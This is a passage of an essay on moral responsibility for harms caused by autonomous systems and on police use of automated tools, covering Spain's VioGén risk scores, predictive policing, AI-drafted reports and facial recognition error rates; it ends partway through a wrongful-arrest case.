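In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) develops this kind of answer into a theory. In one of her examples, David manages an excellent care home and introduces robots that help residents stand up. Specialists in ageing and physical therapy helped make the robots safe, and the robots adapt to each resident's preferences. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot pulls too hard and wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this or could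 have stopped it.

Porter accepts that nobody had the usual knowledge or control at that moment. But she argues that responsibility traces back to the people who decided to delegate the task. They are those who delegate on the spot, as David did, and those who designed the robot for this purpose and approved it. The harm is attributable to all of them, which means others may judge them morally for it.

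They also deserve blame if they were negligent. For Porter, they are to blame too if they ignored moral values when they assessed the risk, or if the robot's purpose did not justify imposing that risk on residents. David could perhaps defend himself, since the robots help residents and spare the staff exhausting work. A manager who bought the same robots solely to dismiss half the staff would have a weaker defence, even if the robots were equally safe.

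This makes it much harder to use a machine's unpredictability as an excuse. *Technology and Society* similarly attributes any future responsibility gap to people's decisions to deploy systems without knowing how they will behave, rather than to the technology's complexity. Under Porter's theory, Tom may still have nobody to blame if everyone involved weighed the risks properly and had good reason to take them. That seems right, because accidents also happen without machines. Tom can still expect somebody to explain what happened, and perhaps to pay for his treatment.

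Goetze compares the makers and users of a system to parents. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, we may not blame the parents as we would if they had thrown the stone, but we expect them to apologise and put things right. Nyholm and Lang similarly propose that those involved with medical systems whose workings nobody can inspect should volunteer to take some responsibility for outcomes that are not strictly their fault. But a company with a lot to lose may not volunteer.

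### Welcome gaps and convenient ones

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are worth having. Most writers on the subject want to close these gaps or show that they don't exist.

His argument concerns choices in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. A doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever she saves, she fails somebody she had a duty to help, and she may feel that she has done wrong even if she chose as well as anyone could. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to somebody else, or by making it themselves and living with the consequences. Each has drawbacks. If the doctor hands the choice to a colleague, for example, the colleague bears the burden. A machine has no conscience, so delegating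 to it can do less harm, but only if nobody then has to carry the responsibility that the doctor was spared.

Danaher admits that some systems make tragic choices more burdensome. His argument also does not cover avoidable errors. If the software chose the younger patient because it had confused the two patients' records, its mistake was not a tragic choice. Even when the choice is tragic, the family of the patient who died can reasonably ask how the software made it. The hospital can be required to answer them even if the doctor is spared guilt.

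Chiodo is suspicious of the relief that Danaher welcomes. For Kant, autonomy makes people free and moral, and therefore liable to blame. Chiodo suggests that people now describe machines as autonomous partly to escape this burden, and use them as scapegoats. Her example is a university committee she served on, which used automated systems to assess academics' publications. The systems were designed mainly for scientific and technical work and misjudged some humanities articles. The committee kept using them, partly, she thinks, because its members could then blame the system for any mistake. The people who had chosen to automate the assessment became invisible to the colleagues they assessed.

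This is one person's interpretation of her colleagues' motives, and saving time would also explain why they kept the systems. But the word "autonomous" can obscure responsibility even if nobody intends it to. Technology and Society gives the example of drones that count as autonomous because they can take off and land by themselves, which is very different from choosing whom to attack. People who miss this difference may wrongly conclude that the drones' operators are less responsible.

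Chiodo's committee could have assessed the humanities articles properly by spending more time on them, so it was not making tragic choices. Danaher's defence of responsibility gaps therefore does not apply to the committee, or to any other organisation that automates decisions it could have made well itself.

### What should become stricter

Holding somebody responsible can mean blaming her, requiring her to explain herself, expecting her to prevent harm, or making her pay for it. A person or company can be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. An insurer pays for accidents it did not cause, and a press officer may have to explain a decision she had no part in.

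The case for a stricter standard is clearest for the duty to prevent harm. Less supervision and greater scale are both reasons to test a system more thoroughly, limit its use and watch for patterns in its errors. This duty falls on people who can still affect the outcome, so making it stricter does not require finding anyone guilty.

The duty to explain should become stricter when automation makes decisions harder to understand or contest. A deployer could meet this duty by recording what information the system used and giving a staff member the authority to correct its decisions. Goetze thinks the deployer should replace the system if nobody can explain how it works. But replacing it would lead to more errors if it were much more accurate than any alternative. A patient might well prefer a reliable diagnosis that nobody can explain to an unreliable one that somebody can, but she can choose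 between them only if somebody tells her she has the option.

Liability to compensate can become stricter without any change in who deserves blame. Under strict liability, Tom would not have to prove that David, the designers or the specialists made a mistake. The care home or the manufacturer would pay, probably through insurance, and would have a financial reason to make the robots safer. But strict liability could discourage people from introducing useful systems, or rich companies might treat the payments as an ordinary expense.

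The public may also be the party that gains from a system and ought to compensate the people it harms. Matthias describes software that looks for lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. This may be the right balance for patients as a whole, but it harms a healthy person who receives a frightening diagnosis and pays for treatment she does not need. If a health service chose the software for everyone's benefit, it could compensate her from public funds.

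None of the four reasons for a higher standard supports blaming people more harshly for the same conduct. Blame depends on what a person intended, knew and controlled, and an automated system often leaves each individual with less knowledge and control. A stricter duty to prevent harm would still lead to more blame indirectly. If engineers have a duty to test a system in bad weather, those who don't are at fault, whereas without that duty they might only have been unlucky.

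Changing compensation law would not be enough by itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that it would be enough "legal solutionism", and object that it does not address how people's moral and social practices should change. Tom could receive a generous payment and never learn why the robot hurt him, and the care home could keep using it in the same way.

### The moral crumple zone

A demand for more responsibility can easily fall on the wrong person. Human operators of automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

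Porter gives an example of how this could happen. Jacinta is travelling in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Stripes of sunlight and shadow prevent the sensors from detecting the child for a few seconds. The car then signals Jacinta to take over, but she has less time than she needs, and the car hits the child. A record of the journey would show that the car signalled her to take over and that she had not done so before it hit the child.

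Simply holding users of self-driving cars to a higher standard would make Jacinta's position worse without making the child safer, because she could not have reacted in time however responsible she felt. But the manufacturer could have improved the sensors, made the car slow down in broken light, or stopped relying on a driver who might be looking elsewhere. Matthias makes the same point about an engineer on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody would hold the engineer responsible if the vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm.

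Jacinta decided to use the car, so on Porter's account she could share responsibility for what it did. But how much she chose depends on what she knew. If the manufacturer had told her that the car might give her too little warning, she would have taken a risk with other people's safety. If the manufacturer had told her that she could relax, the manufacturer's own decision matters much more. An employee whose manager orders her to use a system has made even less of a choice.

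Stricter standards can themselves create crumple zones, in which people with little control take the blame. A company that must name a responsible human for every decision may appoint one person to approve thousands of them, then discipline her when one goes wrong. To avoid this, each party's responsibility has to match what it controls. Operators should use their training and report faults, and they deserve blame if they ignore a warning they had time to act on. Deployers should answer for how much time and authority they give operators, and suppliers should answer for what they learned from their tests.

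### Higher standards and the enhancement claim

The enhancement claim is that more machine autonomy can give people more autonomy if they keep meaningful human control. The higher-standard argument is about what people owe others when they automate. Both can be true, just as driving can give people more freedom even though drivers need a licence and insurance.

A higher standard of responsibility would conflict with the claim that automation enhances autonomy if it required a human to approve every action, because people would then save very little time by delegating. But deployers can often meet a stricter duty of prevention in advance, by testing a system and limiting its use. Part of that duty is already necessary for automation to enhance autonomy, because meaningful control requires somebody to understand the system and accept responsibility for it. A deployer who neglects to learn the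 system's weaknesses therefore fails to meet both the higher standard and the requirements of meaningful control.

Requiring deployers to explain decisions and compensate people for mistakes goes further than requiring meaningful control, because a deployer can control a system very well and still refuse to do either. This may not matter much when people automate their own affairs. It matters a great deal when a police force automates decisions about suspects, since the officers may gain time while the suspects may bear the errors. A suspect who cannot find out why the system singled her out, or get a mistake corrected, may lose some control over her life even if the force keeps control of the system.

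Meeting the higher standard also takes some of the time that automation saves. If a system saves a police force 100 hours of work a day, and testing it, explaining its decisions and correcting its errors takes 30, the force still gains 70 hours. If those tasks take 120 hours, the system is not worth having, and it would seem to save time only if the force left them undone and the people affected suffered the consequences.

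## Do automated tools strengthen or replace police officers' judgement?

An automated tool could help a police officer make better decisions, or it could take over routine work and leave her more time for decisions that need her skill. Either way, her own judgement has to affect what happens. She gains nothing from the tool if she ignores it, but if she does whatever it recommends, it has replaced her judgement, however good its advice is.

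### Forecasts and risk scores

Some predictive tools tell officers where crime is likely. Others estimate how much danger a particular person is in, or poses to somebody else.

Place-based forecasting programs look for patterns in where and when past crimes happened and mark the places where more seem likely. *The ‘uberization of policing’?* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) describes two commercial examples. PredPol uses only the type, place and time of each crime, while HunchLab adds data such as the locations of bars, the dates of sporting events and the weather. The officer sees a map or gets a message on her phone. She can patrol the marked area, consider why the program marked it, or go somewhere else.

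A personal risk score is based on facts about one case. In Spain, an officer handling a report of domestic violence answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, which largely determines what protection the woman receives. An officer who disagrees with the score has to change an official record, which is harder than driving down a different street when they disagree with a forecast of where crime will happen.

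Officers' judgement also shapes the data these tools use. An officer decides whether to detain somebody for a minor offence or let him off with a warning, and this affects what gets recorded. One British officer told Sandhu and Fussey that police data reflect how officers categorise crime rather than what crime occurs.

Such tools are likely to spread. The British government announced a national prototype for predicting crime in August 2025 and plans to have it in use across the country by 2030, according to Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*

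### Officers who distrust the forecast

Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 people in four large UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019, when the forces were developing and trying out predictive software. They spoke to frontline officers, detectives and analysts, and to some of the developers.

A chief inspector who was helping to build one of the programs looked forward to the "uberization of policing". Officers would get directions to a hotspot by phone, much as Uber drivers get directions to passengers, and possibly an instruction to patrol it on foot for 20 minutes. He expected some officers to resist, so he and a developer suggested awarding points for visiting hotspots and publishing the scores. He wanted this because, he said, officers liked to drive on the main roads towards the city centre and so missed the hotspots on side streets.

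Many officers who had used the software were unimpressed. The head of a digital policing unit complained that it predicted retail theft in shopping centres. A detective inspector found that a program for domestic violence pointed her to people she already expected to be involved, and a specialist in the same field felt disrespected by the idea that a machine could replace his expertise. The most sceptical officers said they would switch the software off, or switch it on but rarely follow it. Kent Police, whose trial of PredPol was among the best known, did not renew its licence.

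These officers kept their discretion, but partly by evading the tool. Their claim that it told them nothing new is also hard to judge, because a forecast can easily look obvious once somebody has read it. A force could test the claim by asking officers to mark where they expect crime on a blank map before they see the program's version. If the two maps matched, the officers would be right. If the program also marked side streets that they had left out, and crimes then happened there, the result would support the chief inspector's view.

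Sandhu and Fussey recruited participants through senior officers and personal recommendations, and they do not claim that their results hold for police in general. They also recorded what officers said about the software, which may differ from what those officers do on duty.

### Advice that agrees with the officer

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a system's recommendation even when other evidence shows it makes no sense. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept information that supports what a person already thinks and discount the rest. An officer with this bias would follow a program's advice only when it matched her own view.

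Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested which of these describes police officers better in *‘Just like I thought’*. In 2021 they gave 124 Dutch officers up to three imaginary cases each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case the officer had to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of two places to go. The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would normally prefer. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to escape by motorway in a fast car. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

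The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Across 294 completed cases, the averages were:

| The recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted a recommendation more when it fitted their usual judgement, by about 0.4 points after accounting for repeated answers from the same person. Giving a reason for the recommendation made no statistically significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

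Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but it would be too strong to say that officers trust only advice that agrees with them, because even recommendations that contradicted them scored close to 5 out of 7, well above the middle of the scale. The imaginary cases had no right answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the officers were wise to be suspicious.

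Other research with retired police officers found that explanations combining text and visuals raised the officers' trust in a crime forecast but did not lead them to better decisions. This gives little support to designers' common hope that explanations will help people judge when to trust a system.

### What happens when they disagree

Officers don't simply obey the computer, which would leave every decision to the program. But an officer who follows its advice only when it matches her own view makes the same decisions she would have made without it.

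Suppose an officer and a program each judge whether 100 people need urgent protection. They are both right about 70 of them and both wrong about 5. Of the other 25, the officer is right about 10 and the program about 15. (The numbers are invented.) The result depends entirely on what she does with those 25:

| What the officer does when the program disagrees with her | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
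| Keeps her own view every time | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 82.5 on average |
| Follows the program every time | 85 |
| Picks the right side in 20 of the 25 cases | 90 |

To improve on the program, the officer has to be right in more than 15 of the 25 disagreements. An officer who often overrules it without being good at spotting its mistakes makes things worse. She needs information the program lacks, such as a threat the form didn't cover, and has to recognise when it matters.

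### VioGén in Spain

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to assess the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will attack her again. Police have since carried out more than eight million assessments in almost 900,000 cases, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). The system has been in use long enough to show how officers treat a tool they are used to.

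An officer interviews the woman, gathers available information from witnesses, documents and police records, and fills in the form. The designers chose questions about facts that seemed to go with repeated violence. Some answers, such as signs that the attacker is jealous or suicidal, count for more than others. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén from its early stages, called it a "simple algorithm" in a statement for AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, but declined to reveal the formula.

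The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025, sets the current rules. The software assigns each case a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme. Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but the rules give them no equivalent power to lower it. Even if nothing new happens, they must reassess an extreme case within 72 hours, a high one within seven days and a medium one within thirty.

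Officers have rarely changed VioGén's result. Journalists and campaigners usually say that officers accept it in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch traces this figure to a 2014 study, and officials were still giving about the same figure ten years later. The figure describes older versions of VioGén, so the rate may be different under the 2025 rules.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) presents VioGén as a case of automation bias because officers mostly trusted the scores despite warning signs. The acceptance rate alone can't establish this. It includes cases in which officers would have chosen the same level anyway, and officers have already used their judgement to fill in the form. If the software were wrong in 5% of cases and officers corrected exactly those, they would also accept its result 95% of the time. Individual cases are better evidence that something went wrong.

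### Two women the police sent home

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. An officer went through 35 questions that night, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

The New York Times investigated her case and others in an article that The Star also ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. Neighbours had heard her screams, but they told the reporters that the police never interviewed them. The formula may have had very little information, so it isn't clear that it was at fault. But the score made the matter look settled. When her brother-in-law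 later asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low.

A Spanish court ruled on a similar failure in 2020, described by Del Pozo Pérez (2023) in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*. A woman had reported her husband and asked for a protection order. The software rated her risk as low, and the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time, without looking any further. They had left out that her husband had a record of domestic violence, that she was injured and he was not, and that their children had been present. The judge refused the order, partly because of the police rating. The husband killed her a month later, and the court found against the interior ministry.

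This appears to be the case of Stefany González Escarraman, which The Star also reports, but in The Star's version the software itself produced the lowest rating. If Del Pozo Pérez is right, the officers disagreed with the software and made a bad rating worse. In that case, she needed somebody to ask more questions, and more authority to overrule the software would not have saved her.

Del Pozo Pérez also criticises the judge for relying too heavily on the police rating, which should have been one piece of evidence among others. The officers and the judge all had the authority to reassess the risk, but none of them did. The officers could tell themselves that the software had already assessed it, and the judge could tell herself that the officers had.

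### How good are the scores?

By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry would not release their scores, but the Times found scores for 98 women in judicial reports from 2010 to 2022. The system had rated 55 of those women at negligible or low risk.

In 2024, 83% of the women in the system had a rating below medium. If the scores were unrelated to risk, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have had such a rating, but only 55 did. On these figures, men killed women rated medium or higher at nearly four times the rate of the others, even though the higher-rated women were supposed to get more protection. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different periods. The ministry also points out that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. Still, the scores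 seem to contain real information, and an officer would be wrong to disregard them.

The officer would be just as foolish to treat a low rating as a sign that the woman is safe. According to the ministry, 14% of women with a low rating reported further harm, as did 8% of those in the lowest category. The 2025 rules abolish that category, and "low" now means roughly the risk expected for an average woman among these victims.

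The ministry credits VioGén with helping to reduce violence, and according to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to about 15%. The software may well have helped, but the police were also following up cases more systematically, and the figures don't separate the effect of the formula from that of the visits and phone calls.

VioGén keeps changing. It came under scrutiny again in January 2026 after a 33-year-old woman whose risk had been rated low was killed in Málaga province, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). Officials plan to add new warning signs, including attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that by December 2026 the ministry was preparing a new protocol, which the next government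 will have to implement.

### Why some officers defer and others don't

British officers mocked their software's forecasts, while Spanish officers nearly always accepted VioGén's score. Part of the reason may be how long they had used the software. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have used reliable systems for years. The Spanish police were also sceptical of VioGén at first, but then it became part of their daily routine. The British officers were talking about software on trial, and they might have lost their scepticism after using it for ten years.

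Officers also differ in what they know beforehand. An officer who has patrolled the same streets for years has her own idea of where burglaries happen, but a young officer meeting a frightened woman for the first time may have no view of her case. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, thinks the system is useful for this kind of officer. He is probably right, but an officer with no view of the case is also the least likely to notice when the system is wrong.

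An officer may also have reasons not to disagree with the system. If she raises a woman's risk level, other officers have to find time for extra patrols. If she leaves the level unchanged and something terrible happens, she can at least say that she followed the system.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Officials usually promise that a person will make the final decision. In El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026), Fernando Miró, who leads the research centre reviewing VioGén, says the ministry has drawn a "red line" against letting an algorithm decide by itself. British police chiefs have also agreed that AI should support human judgement and not replace it.

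Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks promises of human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to provide it. The policies then make a faulty tool look acceptable, because somebody is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. Green wants an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the tool.

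This objection is strongest against a police force whose policy only permits officers to disagree, and weaker against one that has measured what its officers do. In the invented example above, the force could find out how many of the 25 disagreements the officer gets right by recording her own assessment next to the program's. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told the Times that people should say what they would decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This would take an officer a minute or two and make it much harder for her to persuade herself afterwards that she had agreed with the program all along.

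In a British case, a series of human checks failed to stop the spread of false information from an AI tool. In 2025 West Midlands Police were involved in a decision to stop fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match in Birmingham that November. Part of the case against the fans came from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, including a reference to an earlier match against West Ham United that never took place. Karanasios recounts that senior officers repeated the false information in safety meetings and in evidence to members of parliament.

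A parliamentary committee blamed the mistake on a lack of scrutiny. Officers may have believed the claim because a computer had produced it, or because it supported a decision they already favoured. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and both may be. Anyone could have caught the mistake by looking up the fixture.

### Reports that officers no longer write

Police officers spend much of their time writing reports, which seems a promising task to automate. Programs such as Axon's Draft One turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft, which the officer edits and signs.

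It is uncertain whether AI drafting saves officers the time it promises. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in an American police department, covering 755 reports by 85 officers, in which AI assistance made no significant difference to how long a report took. One department's experience with an early product isn't conclusive, and today's models write better drafts. But a faster draft saves time only if checking it is quicker than writing the report would have been. An officer who normally needs 30 minutes saves 20 if she checks an instant draft in 10. If she goes through the recording properly to make sure that nothing is missing, she may save nothing, so the easiest way to save time is to check less.

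Formosa's examples of delegation suggest that any time an officer saves adds to her autonomy only if she has some say in how she spends it. In parts of Spain, a single officer has more than 100 victims of domestic violence to look after, according to a police union. An hour saved there would go straight to the next case, which might be a very good use of it but would not give the officer more control over her work.

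Drafting software also raises the question of whose account a police report is. A report is partly an officer's testimony about what she saw, what she believed at the time and why she acted as she did. Suppose she shouts "stop resisting" at a man during an arrest, and the software writes that he resisted. She remembers that his arm was trapped under him. If she corrects the sentence, the report is still her account, and it may be better than the one she would have written at the end of a long shift. If she skims the draft and signs it, she has testified that he resisted, which she didn't see.

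An officer who only edits an automated draft can still be its author, as long as she can vouch for every statement from her own knowledge and explain it. Omissions are harder to deal with than errors. The microphone does not record that the man looked ill, or that she was afraid, and a fluent draft gives her no reason to notice the gap. Reading the draft first may also affect what she remembers. She could guard against both problems by writing a few lines of her own before she opens it, and the force could keep the original draft so that a lawyer can see what she changed.

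### What officers need

An officer needs time, especially before the tool produces a result. Francisco Javier Curto, a commander in Seville, told the Times that his teams receive about 20 new cases of violence against women every day and could not protect everyone. Software that ranks the cases helps him. But an officer who has to rush the interview gives the software poor information and then has nothing else to check the result against.

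Officers need training in how to interview victims as well as how to use the program. One woman in southern Spain, whom the Times calls Luz, repeatedly got a low risk rating because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and she knew some of them personally. After a specialist lawyer helped her give better answers, her rating rose to extreme and she got protection around the clock. Officers also have to learn what the tool leaves out and how often it is wrong. Karanasios's research with English forces, which is not yet published, suggests that officers do best when they both trust and mistrust the tool's advice, though this is hard to teach.

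The authority to disagree with a tool does little for officers' judgement if they are penalised for using it. Awarding points for visiting hotspots would have penalised officers who had a good reason to be elsewhere. Spain's rule that officers may raise but not lower the software's rating is a sensible compromise, because the worst mistake is to leave a woman in danger unprotected. The rule would have stopped the officers in the 2020 case from recording a lower level than the software gave. But it also prevents officers from correcting a rating that is too high, even when somebody else needs the patrol car more.

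Officers also need to find out when they were wrong, which is the hardest condition to meet in police work. Suppose two streets each have ten offences a month, and the police record five in the street they patrol often and two in the other. A program trained on these records sends them back to the first street, where they find more offences and conclude that the forecast was right. They don't find out about the eight they missed in the other street. Sandhu and Fussey's participants knew this problem well. With VioGén, the police learn that a low rating was wrong when somebody attacks the woman again and she reports it. If they rate her as high risk and nothing happens, they can't tell whether they protected her or she was never in much danger.

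Outsiders could help to find such errors, but the ministry refused repeated offers from Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, to examine VioGén from the inside for free. Eticas then carried out an external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, in which 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with the system. The ministry replied that 31 interviews were far too few to judge a system that had made more than five million assessments, according to an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. This is a fair criticism of the sample, but the ministry had refused to share its own larger one.

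## What happens to the autonomy of the people being policed?

A woman who reports her husband to the Spanish police is asking for their help, though she has no say in the software that scores her. Most people affected by police technology have not asked for anything. A commuter does not choose to have a face-recognition camera on his route, and a defendant does not choose the program that estimates for a judge how likely he is to reoffend. In the examples that favour the enhancement claim, people chose their machines. Sally, for example, wanted her robot, uses it for her own purposes, and can get rid of it.

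### Why consent cannot justify police technology

The police cannot rely on consent, because the people they most want to find would refuse, and in practice they don't ask anyone else either. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on face recognition in London, records the claimants' concern that the police can scan people without their consent or knowledge. The police have no interest in the overwhelming majority of the people they scan.

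British Transport Police put up signs near their live facial recognition cameras and offer another route to anyone who wants to avoid them, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The other route helps people who have time to take it, but those who would miss their train have less of a choice, and walking past a sign is weak evidence that they consent to being scanned.

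Without consent, respect for people's autonomy must depend on how the police obtain and use their power. The public should authorise the technology through rules that bind the police. Officers should give reasons to anyone they act against, and that person needs a real chance to show that the officers are wrong.

Public authorisation for live facial recognition in Britain is still rather limited. The police rely on their general common-law duty to prevent and detect crime and on policies they write themselves, although the government plans a specific law. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the London policy and lost. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's commissioner called the ruling a victory for public safety. But the judges, Holgate and Farbey,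 decided only whether the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions about using the cameras. The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use them and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The judges also said the technology's merits were not their concern.

Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports a survey in which only 11% of people opposed facial recognition. But a majority may approve of a system partly because they expect its mistakes to affect other people.

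### What people could reasonably endorse

*Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) proposes a test for cases in which nobody has asked for consent. An action is permissible only if it follows "principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse". The test draws on the work of philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon, who ask whether we can justify an action to each person separately. A large public benefit therefore does not automatically make up for a serious wrong to one person.

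People can't reasonably reject a rule just because it is bad for them. A burglar might prefer that the police had no way of finding burglars, but he expects their help if somebody robs him, so he can't reasonably reject every means of providing that help.

Rubel and colleagues consider four things when they apply the test to an automated system:

- how reliable it is
- whether it judges people on matters for which they are responsible
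- how much is at stake
- whether it burdens some groups more than others.

Rubel and colleagues use the example of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after considering his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Researchers associated with its developer found it accurate in about 68% of cases. Its questionnaire covers matters a defendant is not responsible for, such as whether his parents separated and whether anyone in his family has been to jail. Loomis faced prison, the harshest punishment in Wisconsin. The developer had warned against using COMPAS for sentencing. Rubel and colleagues think a defendant could more plausibly endorse the same program if officials used it to decide who should get drug treatment.

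Applying the test requires looking at how a system works and what happens to people when it is wrong about them. The test alone cannot settle the matter, because people can disagree about how reliable a system must be.

### How live face recognition works

Live face recognition looks for wanted people in a crowd as they walk past. It has five steps:

1. The police put together a watchlist of photographs. In London in 2026 the lists mostly contained between 17,000 and 18,700 people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).
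2. A camera films the people who pass, and software converts each face into a set of numbers that describes its features.
3. The software compares these numbers with those for every face on the watchlist and scores how similar they are.
4. If no score reaches a set threshold, the system deletes the passer-by's numbers immediately and blurs her face on the officers' screen. If a score does reach it, the officers get an alert.
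5. Officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop her. If they do, they can question her before deciding whether to arrest her or let her go.

A human is therefore in the loop for each stop, but nobody approves each scan.

London's police set the threshold at 0.64 throughout 2026. This is a point on the software's scale and does not mean that a match is 64% likely to be right. Suppose a wanted man in a cap scores 0.62, and a stranger who looks like somebody on the list scores 0.66. The police miss the man and get an alert about the stranger. A threshold of 0.60 would flag the man but produce more alerts about strangers, while 0.68 would spare this stranger but miss more wanted people. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to divide the errors between innocent passers-by and the people an offender might hurt next.

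### A small error rate in a large crowd

Imagine that 50,000 people pass a camera in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 90% of those ten and gives one false alert for every 10,000 other people. Officers then look at the pictures and correctly reject three of the false alerts. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Pass the camera | Cause an alert | Officers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
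| People on the watchlist | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 49,990 | about 5 | about 2 |
| Total | 50,000 | about 14 | about 11 |

The software wrongly flags only one in 10,000 people who are not on the list, but about five of its 14 alerts are wrong. The human check helps a good deal, but two of the 11 people officers stop are still the wrong people. An officer who has heard only the "one in 10,000" figure may trust an alert far too much, which would strengthen any automation bias.

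The result also depends on who is in the crowd. If only one wanted person walked past, the same system would produce about five false alerts and probably one true one. In a similar case, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false.

### What tests and police records show

London's results are much better than those in the invented example. Between 6 January and 16 October 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded roughly 4.6 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, or about one false alert for every 270,000 faces. At that rate, scanning a crowd of 50,000 each day would produce a false alert about one day in five. Roughly half of the alerts led to an arrest, and officers took no action on about a third. A correct match doesn't always mean the police want to arrest the person,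 and Big Brother Watch (2025) has complained that most of the people flagged in the previous year were not wanted for arrest.

These records can't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. To measure this, the National Physical Laboratory, the British measurement institute, tested the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police by putting volunteers on a watchlist and sending them past the cameras. It reported in 2023 that, at a threshold of 0.6, the live system recognised 89% of these volunteers. With a watchlist of 10,000, the system gave a false alert for about one in 6,000 other people. London's current threshold of 0.64 is stricter, which helps to explain why false alerts are now so rare, but presumably also makes the system miss more wanted people.

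### Searching for a face after a crime

Retrospective face recognition starts with a picture of somebody the police cannot identify. The picture may come from a security camera, a phone or a member of the public. Software compares it with a database, such as photographs of people the police have held in custody, and returns possible matches. An investigator decides whether any of them shows the same person. The police should look for other evidence before they arrest anyone.

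This kind of search has attracted less public controversy than live cameras, but its mistakes can be harder to correct. An officer in the street can talk to the person the system flagged, whereas a detective may be looking at a photograph of someone in another state. The databases can also be much larger than a watchlist. Suppose a database holds a million photographs, and one innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to count as a match. The search will return about ten innocent people, and they will be the only matches if the culprit isn't in the database. The investigator then has to judge between faces that are easy to confuse, because the software selected them for their resemblance to the culprit.

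Britain's data protection regulator audited both kinds of search in London. All three of its urgent recommendations concerned retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

### Three failures of human checking

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she had never visited. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had been investigating a similar case, ran the suspects' fake identity cards through their own face-recognition software, which led them to Lipps (Ratanpal, 2026). Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the state's intelligence centre had also received the surveillance photographs (KFGO, *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation*, 2026). Prosecutors also reviewed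 the case, but it was her own lawyer who found bank records showing that she had been shopping in Tennessee at the time (Gall, *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*, 2026).

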